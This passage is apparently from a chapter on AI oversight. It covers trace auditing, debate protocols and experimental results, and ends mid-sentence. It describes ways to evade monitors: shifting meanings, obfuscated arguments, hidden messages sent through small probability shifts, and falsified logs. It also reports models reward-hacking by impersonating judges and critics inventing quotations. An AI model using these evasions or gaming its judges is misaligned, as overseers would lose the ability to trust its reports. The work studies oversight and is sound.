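Tracing can't reveal what the record never captured. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss flaws that leave no sign in the logs. Their test did not measure how often this happens, because when they added a flaw to a project's code, they also changed the logs to match. A missing entry is also ambiguous, since the agent may have done the work without saving it or never done it at all. If the hospital's agent claims to have tested Program B on last winter's data but the trace shows no such run, the overseer can ask the agent to run the test again and save the output.

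The agent may also have written much of the trace. None of these experiments tested an agent that deliberately falsified its result files, and such files could pass a check like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues built. Logs that other software records outside the agent's control are better evidence than notes and tables that the agent could edit.

A trace can also contain an important fact that nobody looks for. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents involving AI agents that analyze climate and other Earth-science data. In one, an agent lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model, substituted another version and accurately recorded the change in its log. The substitution changed what the combined results meant, but a reader would learn of it only by auditing the log. An overseer can look for such changes by asking whether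 the agent used every dataset it was supposed to, and what it did when one was unavailable.

Errors are hardest to trace when the report matches the record but the method is wrong. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that analyzed the water balance of large river basins but failed to adjust for how much of each grid cell was land. The values in its figure were within a few percent of the correct ones, and the program ran without an error message. Every number in the figure would have traced to a result file, so to find the error, an overseer would have had to look for a step missing from the code.

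In another incident, an agent took a climate model's projection, subtracted a dataset based partly on past observations, and interpreted the difference as climate change. The difference also included the model's bias. The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past, which largely cancels that bias. Both datasets were sound and the subtraction was in the record, but the mistake was discovered only when a reviewer questioned whether the comparison was valid.

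## How an opponent can narrow a check to one disputed step

The reviewer who caught that mistake knew enough about climate models to question the comparison. An overseer without that knowledge could have the complete trace and still not know what to ask. A second model might be able to identify the right question, and rewarding it for exposing errors would give it an incentive to look for them. The overseer would then only have to decide whether the flaw the model points out is real.

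Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game called debate. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements for opposite sides. A human judge, who knows less than the models do, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one model wins only if the other loses. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, but the same procedure could help an overseer check finished work.

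"AI Safety via Debate" bases its proposal on the claim that in a debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one task to another.

### Following a single line of argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large code change, and another reviews it and claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The human judge can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding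 the rest of the code.

A complete defense of the code would have to cover every function and every possible objection. The debate stays short because it follows only one path through those arguments, and each side has an incentive to choose the path that most weakens the other's case.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how quickly this can narrow a dispute. Suppose a defender claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has time to test one number but not a thousand. The defender must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. If the defender gives 95 for the lower half, which is correct, and 74 for the upper, the challenger disputes the 74. The defender then splits the upper half in the same way. After at most ten splits, a single number remains, such as 779, which the defender has counted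 as prime. The judge can easily confirm that 779 is 19 × 41. A range of a million numbers would take only 20 splits.

In theory, narrowing a check to one disputed step greatly extends what a judge can decide. A judge who checks a single model's solution can only handle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real models do not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

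### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

When Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried out debates between people, they found that dishonest debaters often escaped by using an ambiguous word and changing its meaning later. In a simple example, a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. The debater has counted 5 twice, but each answer sounds right to a judge who sees only that part of the debate.

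Their remedy, published in 2020, was a form of cross-examination in which the challenger may question a copy of the opponent saved when it made the statement. This copy has no information about which part of the argument the challenger later disputed, so it can't adapt its answer to the dispute.

In the example, the challenger asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7, and the claim that there are two is false. If both ranges include 5, they overlap, and the debater can't add the two counts. If the copies give different answers, the challenger can quote them to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only when one side quotes from it.

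This resembles asking a model the same question in separate sessions, except that an opponent picks the question after seeing where the argument is weak. In the hospital report, the agent might defend the 4.2 by taking "average error" to mean the average over all days, then defend the comparison with Program A by taking it to mean the average over weekdays. A copy of the agent saved before the dispute would have to choose one meaning. Saving a copy is easy with software. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested using a teammate who leaves the room and later answers from the debater's notes.

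A fixed meaning helps only if the opponent gives one. A debater might avoid giving one by calling every question badly framed, and the judge would then have to recognize the evasion.

### Reading 23 bits of a million-step computation

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They also use the term "cross-examination", but their challenger names a faulty step instead of questioning an earlier copy.

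They treat the work as a computation made of gates, which are tiny operations that each take two bits (zeros or ones) and return one. The debate has three stages:

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger either accepts the result or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the last gate's output contradicts the answer the defender is arguing for, the challenger can name that gate instead.
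3. The judge reads which gate the challenger named, then reads that gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

This works because correct steps from correct inputs lead to a correct answer. If the defender's answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, and the challenger can name it. If the defender has done everything correctly, any gate that the challenger names will pass the check. The honest side can therefore always win, and the judge reads at most

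log₂(size) + 3 bits

where "size" is the number of gates. For a million gates, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so naming a gate takes 20 bits and checking it takes three more, for a total of 23. Doubling the computation adds only one bit, and a billion gates would need 33.

Without the challenger, a judge who checked one gate at random would find a single faulty gate once in a million tries on average. The method saves work only for the judge, since the defender has to write out a million values and the challenger may have to test them all. It therefore makes sense when a model's time costs much less than the judge's.

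The paper's main theorem extends this to debates in general. If a judge could settle a debate with a reasonably quick procedure, the defender can carry out that procedure for the judge, and the challenger can point to one faulty step in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The researchers give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but this is better understood as a minimum. They prove that the judge must read about that many whenever the answer depends on every bit of the input, but their formula would allow up to 43 if the judge's procedure took a trillion steps.

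### What the proof assumes

The work has to consist of small steps that the judge can check from their inputs. The average error in the hospital report qualifies, since the agent adds the daily errors and divides by the number of days. A prediction that Program B will also forecast better at other hospitals does not qualify, because no fixed series of small steps leads from the test results to that conclusion.

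The theorem also assumes that the data and the method are fixed in advance. The agent that forgot to adjust its river basins for land area could have won a debate about whether it had carried out its own program correctly. To expose that error, a challenger would have to dispute the choice of method, a question that is usually harder to break into small steps.

The challenger must also be able to find the fault. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but a challenger needs much less when the defender has written out every gate, because it can test each one in turn. When the work is less formal, the challenger may not recognize the error. If the two sides are copies of one model, or similar models from different companies, they may share a mistaken assumption that neither disputes.

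Finally, the judge has to be right about the disputed step. An error here is more serious than in a random check because a debater chose the step. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000. This would hardly matter in a random check of a single step. But a computation of a million steps would contain about 100 that this judge would wrongly reject, and a dishonest challenger who knew the judge's weaknesses could name one of them. A dishonest defender could also put its error where the judge was likely to miss it. The judge's accuracy on the most confusing steps therefore matters more than its accuracy on a typical one.

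### Flaws that neither side can locate

A debater can also win with an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in it. In 2020, Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know the argument is flawed because its conclusion is false, but finding the flaw would take more computing power than either has.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that this number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these statements about the intervals must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor. Widely used encryption depends on how difficult that is.

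Barnes and Christiano also found a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks some statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two statements imply F, so one of them must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The honest debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each statement with a similar pair, so that exactly one of the four new statements is false, and continue in the same way. After 20 rounds, the argument has more than a million pieces, only one of them false. An honest debater who has to guess at each round will reach it about once in a million debates, no better than the judge's random check.

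The judge can't side with a challenger just for saying, "There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it." A dishonest challenger could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The problem also arises outside mathematics. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments with such hard-to-find flaws for every physics puzzle they had been using in their debates.

One solution is to make the defender write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a method that lets the honest side win with limited computing power, but according to the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the defender must supply the entire argument in a form that a human could judge. For a code change, the defender would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Debate would no longer spare the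 defender from writing out the many lines of argument that nobody disputes.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

The same paper proposes a different solution, called prover–estimator debate, in which the challenger doesn't have to locate the flaw. The defender is called the prover and the challenger the estimator:

1. The prover breaks its claim into several smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true, and how they depend on each other.
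3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

In each round, the prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error is large. Suppose a dishonest prover presents 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true and still hold that the overall claim is false, because it expects exactly one of the 100 to fail. The prover can't point to any probability that is clearly unreasonable, so it gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

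The same tactic could defeat an honest prover. A dishonest estimator might put slightly too much doubt on each of 100 true claims, and these small doubts could add up to the rejection of a correct conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

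probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, reversing the majority would mean overturning a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of those in favor. A doubt of 25% about each supporting study could therefore be enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all 100 steps of an argument to be right, ρ is 100, and a doubt of 1% about each step could be enough.

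An unstable argument does not help a false claim, because the estimator can still win on average. However, the protocol may reject correct arguments that depend on every step, as mathematical proofs do. The researchers suggest having software check such proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on a particular one. The bound on the estimator's computing needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, and for ten claims it includes a factor of more than a billion. The researchers corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

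### Picking a claim at random, with the right odds

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, several of the same researchers gave a simpler method for the same stable arguments (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The challenger can either show that the defender's argument is too sensitive, in which case the defender loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue the debate there.

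Suppose the defender, an AI agent doing social science, has to show that a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support its statistical assumption. It says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so the agent must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If the agent had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The challenger could therefore object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

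When the smaller claims need support from still smaller ones, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64. About 190 repeated debates would then catch a false claim 95% of the time, with the judge deciding one bottom-level claim in each. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking the whole argument would mean judging nearly a million claims. Even 190 judgments may be too many, though. An overseer with time for only 30 would be guaranteed only about a 38% chance of catching the false claim.

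This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The challenger needs to know only how strongly the conclusion depends on each smaller claim, not which of those claims are false. Li and colleagues prove that no other method of this kind can do substantially better if the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Sensitive arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers find additional structure in how people judge.

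### What an honest debate can still convey

A debate can reach a correct verdict and still give the judge an unfair picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Everything it reports is accurate, but it can choose evidence that subtly blames poor maintenance, which nobody asked it to assess. The paper shows that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate to influence what the judge believes about something else, not that honest debaters lose.

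One version of debate deals with computations that involve chance. At each step, the defender reports a probability for the next bit, and the debaters draw the bit at random using that probability. The challenger makes its own estimate and objects only if the two probabilities differ noticeably, because even honest estimates vary a little. A defender can use this tolerance to send a hidden message.

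For example, suppose the true probability is 50% at each of 10,000 steps, and the challenger can't object to a difference of one percentage point. The defender reports 51% throughout to signal "yes" and 49% to signal "no". The record will contain about 5,100 ones for "yes" or 4,900 for "no", with a typical variation of 50. Someone who knew the code could read the message correctly about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues prove more generally that small shifts barely change the defender's chance of winning, while the information they carry builds up over the debate.

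They also suggest letting the challenger object when the defender's reports lean in one direction over many steps. This catches smaller shifts, but the judge has to examine more of the record. It also limits only this way of passing information and wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true evidence to present. The hospital's agent might win every debate about the claims in its report without mentioning that Program B failed during the flu season. The omission would come up only if the challenger knew about it and had a reason to raise it.

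### What theory has not settled

A challenger may also know about a flaw and not reveal it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider what a developer must show before relying on a research agent trained through debate. Besides sound human judgments and a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, it needs evidence that the models aren't holding back strategies that would earn a high reward, such as a good counterargument that they want to hide from people. One idea is to keep training the challenger against an unchanged defender. If the defender's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it was already playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain such evidence reliably, and they don't think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible today.

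Even if honesty is the best strategy, a model may not learn it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on how people can oversee more capable systems should center on learning. Learnability also matters when choosing between protocols. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with their method than with prover–estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does.

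The 23-bit result has also not been tested in practice. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read as little as the theorem predicts in debates between real language models. They also leave open whether the bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is itself a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

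## Debate and one-sided questioning compared in experiments

Most experiments on debate with real judges have used a looser version than the theory describes, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner instead of ruling on one disputed step. Their results bear on whether an overseer who doubts a report should simply question the agent that wrote it or have a second model argue against it. Adding an opponent costs more and gives the overseer more to read, so it is worthwhile only if it exposes more errors.

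### How consultancy isolates the opponent's effect

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In consultancy, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and questions a single expert who argues for one answer. In debate, each answer has its own expert. The researchers let the consultant write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge could get the same amount of argument either way. Any difference in accuracy should then come from having an opposing expert.

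In consultancy experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Most agents are right more than half of the time, so these experiments may make questioning a single model look worse than it would be in practice.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions, and neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

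Michael and colleagues found that debate helped the following year. Their debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. The judge had only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. About half of the judges' errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, errors most often came from an honest debater missing a useful argument or quotation. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

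Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that model debaters helped judges on the same kind of stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy.

Some human judges could question the debaters after each round, but they were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. In consultancy, judges' most common error was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who hasn't read the story has little idea which passage to ask about, but in a debate, an opponent who has read it can quote the passage. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

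These results left open whether debate helps a judge reason or only reveals hidden evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used model judges on nine tasks, six of which had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and letting the judge read the article worked better still. On mathematics, coding and logic questions, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

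### Ten technical topics and 507 judgments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy. The false one is that it never generated any plasma.

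Participants first picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, including 92 in the main debate experiment and 80 in consultancy.

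Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen participants switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, although participants changed their minds more often, with 16 switching to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. Questioning a single persuasive model may therefore make people more certain without making them more accurate.

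The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower than the consultancy group's, so debate had more errors to correct. Before seeing the specific statements, participants said whether they believed a more general claim, for example that humans have achieved controlled fusion on Earth. Those who got this wrong made up 49% of the debate group and 40% of the consultancy group. In the debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which accounts for most of debate's improvement but is still worse than guessing.

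The final scores, 53 correct out of 92 and 39 out of 80, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The stronger evidence for debate is the statistically significant improvement within its own group. But that group's final score of 57.6% is modest for a question with two options, and the sample is too small to rule out that the judges were still guessing.

An earlier experiment had more even starting points. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final accuracy of human judges in the four experiments was:

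| Subject | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story (2023) | People | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden story (2024) | Models | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Models | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Technical topics (2026) | Models | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate led by 9 or 10 points each time, but the level of accuracy varied much more. One likely reason is that software in the story experiments confirmed that quotations were genuine, so neither side could invent them, while participants judging technical topics had no comparable way to confirm what the debaters told them. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which it was right.

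Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of three participants who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident participants' votes counted for more. People who discussed a debate and then answered again did no better than they had after reading it. Voting therefore helped somewhat, but it requires three people to read each debate.

### Weaker models as judges

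An overseer might save that time by having a model judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tried eight models, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. The other five showed no significant change.

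These judges started with much higher scores than the human participants, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. A debate could teach them little, but a persuasive false argument could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when they instructed it to start from a false belief about the topic, and slightly more accurate when they gave it a true belief.

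### When the model chooses its own answer

In the comparisons so far, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, whereas a real agent defends whatever answer it has reached. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose, and the judge was as easily convinced by wrong choices as by correct ones. The judge's rejection of an answer would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it would provide almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, though it also accepted slightly fewer of the correct ones.

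In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a setup closer to checking finished work. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and argued its case. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

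The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Adding a critic raised scores in three of five model pairings. The two pairings tested on logic puzzles gained 14.0 and 15.7 points. Of the three tested on programming problems, one gained 14.0 points with the original instructions to the judge and 7.3 with simpler ones, and the other two did not change significantly.

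Where the critic helped, judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the programming problems, adding a second defender did not help judges as much as adding a critic, so the critic's benefit there did not come only from more computing or argument.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. The researchers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and found that the judges in these pairings had worked through the problem themselves at least 78% of the time. In one of the other pairings, the judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. That judge mostly summarized what the critic had said, and a hurried person could easily do the same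 with a second model's opinion.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. An overseer could therefore ask for a single critique and skip the rebuttals. However, the evidence comes from only five pairings, and the ones that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

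### Training models to win debates

A critic's training affects how useful its objections are. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's ratings are the reward for training another. Reward hacking happens when the trained model learns to exploit errors in the ratings, so its reward rises without its work improving. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. Researchers have since studied whether this training also improves the models' own answers.

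In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the vote and received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

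Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and nearly every solution contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline without one, and stayed close to that peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in practice because a developer with no answer key could not tell when the baseline's accuracy had started to fall.

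The critic exploited the judge too. The judge favored longer text, so in early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The critic still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for this weakness. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also cite a similar experiment on easier problems, in which the solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

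A critic that almost never concedes will object to true claims as well as false ones, so only the content of its objections could help an overseer. An ordinary model that is free to agree may therefore be more useful for checking a report than one trained to win debates.

Another experiment also suggests that an ordinary critic is enough. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and favoring those a judge rated highest. On programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critique before the judge's rating removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. The main analysis covered only 28 questions in three subjects, and this kind of selection is a rough substitute for training.

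### When questioning one model can be enough

An overseer often has no opponent to argue against the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person reviewing one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, and they work out when that person can still reach a reliable verdict. In their method, the person does not count the model's explanations as evidence and relies only on checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, someone who doubts that a conference schedule is free of conflicts can check randomly chosen requirements against fixed records of speakers and rooms.

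Suppose a false claim would pass each check at most half of the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes, and the person accepts the claim only after five passes. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

However, each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim will pass all five with a probability of

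0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

More checks would let through fewer false claims but reject more true ones. They would also leave the person less time for each one, which could lead to more mistakes. Splitting a long check into short ones helps if the short ones are easier by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of having more checks.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this mathematical result on people. They ran simulations in which one model questioned another, and the answers that survived questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. Many claims, such as the prediction that Program B will work at other hospitals, also lack a suitable check.

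### From two answers to a 200-claim report

Most of these experiments gave the judge two answers, one of them correct, so the judge knew from the start what was in dispute and the opponent had a better answer to offer. An overseer with the hospital report has 200 claims and no list of alternatives. Someone has to suspect the 4.2 before anyone can debate whether it is Program B's error or Program A's. Elasky and colleagues did not give their judges a second answer, but the judges still considered one solution at a time and knew to check it.

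The share of false claims also differs: a debater was wrong half of the time in the experiments with assigned answers, while about 5% of the claims in the hospital report are false. If a judge is equally likely to misjudge true and false claims, 57.6% accuracy on technical topics means the judge flags 57.6% of false claims and 42.4% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. In the hospital report, the judge would flag about 6 false claims and 81 true ones. Checking 30 of the flagged claims in full would find about two errors on average, compared with 1.5 from 30 random checks. At the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured, the ratio would be about 7, and checking 30 flagged claims would find about eight errors.

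Neither calculation includes the time spent reading the debates. At 600 words each, the limit in the experiment on technical topics, 200 debates would come to 120,000 words, or about eight hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Debating every claim would therefore make sense only if a program did the judging, and the results for model judges are mixed. Fewer debates would be needed if the critic read the whole report and disputed only the claims it flagged as wrong. None of these experiments tested whether a critic can pick out a few false claims from a long report.

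A real overseer has one advantage over the judges in these experiments. The judges could not open the story or look up the fusion record, but the overseer can open the hospital agent's files. If a critic objects that the 4.2 comes from Program A's output, the overseer can settle the dispute by checking the file instead of weighing two persuasive arguments. Checking a single disputed step is closer to the procedure in the proofs than to most of the experiments. The reviewers who questioned DiscoveryAgent's auditing agent could also open files, and the agent they questioned had no assigned answer to defend.

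## Choosing which claims to check and how many

An overseer may settle one objection in a few minutes by opening a file, but a full check can take hours. Flags from questioning or from a critic shorten the list, but the overseer still has to choose which claims to check and when to stop. Tax authorities and audit regulators have long faced the same choice, and they combine random checks with checks of whatever looks suspicious.

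### What random checks find

Suppose an overseer picks n claims at random from a very large set in which a share p are false. The chance that at least one of the n is false is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% of claims false and 30 checks, this gives 79%. The chance is slightly higher in a small report, because every true claim the overseer checks leaves a larger share of false ones among the rest. The exact form for the hospital report, which has 190 true claims among its 200, is

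1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 161/171) ≈ 0.81

Each fraction is the chance that the next claim is true if all the earlier ones were.

Finding one error is much easier than finding most of them. With 51 checks, the overseer has a 95% chance of finding at least one, but will find only about 2.6 of the 10 errors on average.

A sample with no errors is therefore weak reassurance. It would occur 19% of the time in the hospital report, despite its 10 false claims. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample of n checks:

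highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 10% of claims were false, a random sample of 30 would contain no false claims only about 5% of the time. Thirty clean checks are thus compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, or 20 false claims in a report of 200. The exact calculation for a report of that size gives a limit of 17. In a large set of claims, an overseer would need about 300 clean checks to bring the limit down to 1%.

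### Three ways to spend 30 checks

Three hypothetical overseers each receive the hospital report and have time for 30 full checks. One has only a general AI notice, so they check 30 claims at random and find 1.5 errors on average.

Another overseer uses a method that flags suspect claims, perhaps by questioning the agent or comparing its answers. The method has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 12%. It flags about 30 claims, and the overseer checks them all and finds 7 errors. Unlike the recantation example, this one assumes that a program does the questioning and takes none of the overseer's time.

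The last overseer has the same flags but checks 20 of the 30 flagged claims and 10 of the 170 others, choosing at random within each group. This finds about 4.8 errors, nearly all among the flagged claims.

| How the overseer spends 30 checks | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.5 | 3.7 points |
| All on flagged claims | 7.0 | no unbiased estimate |
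| 20 flagged, 10 from the rest | 4.8 | 3.5 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. To estimate the report's error rate, the overseer who divides the checks has to weight each group by its size. Suppose 5 of the 20 flagged claims turn out to be false and all 10 of the others are true. The estimate is

(30 × 25% + 170 × 0%) ÷ 200 = 3.75%

Dividing the 5 errors by the 30 checks would give an error rate of 17%, which is too high because the overseer chose so many suspicious claims. Splitting the checks between suspicious claims and the rest finds three times as many errors as random checking and, with the right weights, estimates the error rate about as precisely.

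Neither estimate is precise. If one of the 10 unflagged claims had been false, the result would have risen from 3.75% to 12.25%. Ten checks also have only a 17% chance of finding any of the three errors the flags missed. Such checks are more useful when the work is regular. If the hospital received a similar report every week, 10 checks per report would total 520 in a year. The overseer could then estimate the error rate among unflagged claims with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

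The advantage of flags depends on their likelihood ratio, L. When a method flags at least 30 claims, checking 30 of them finds on average

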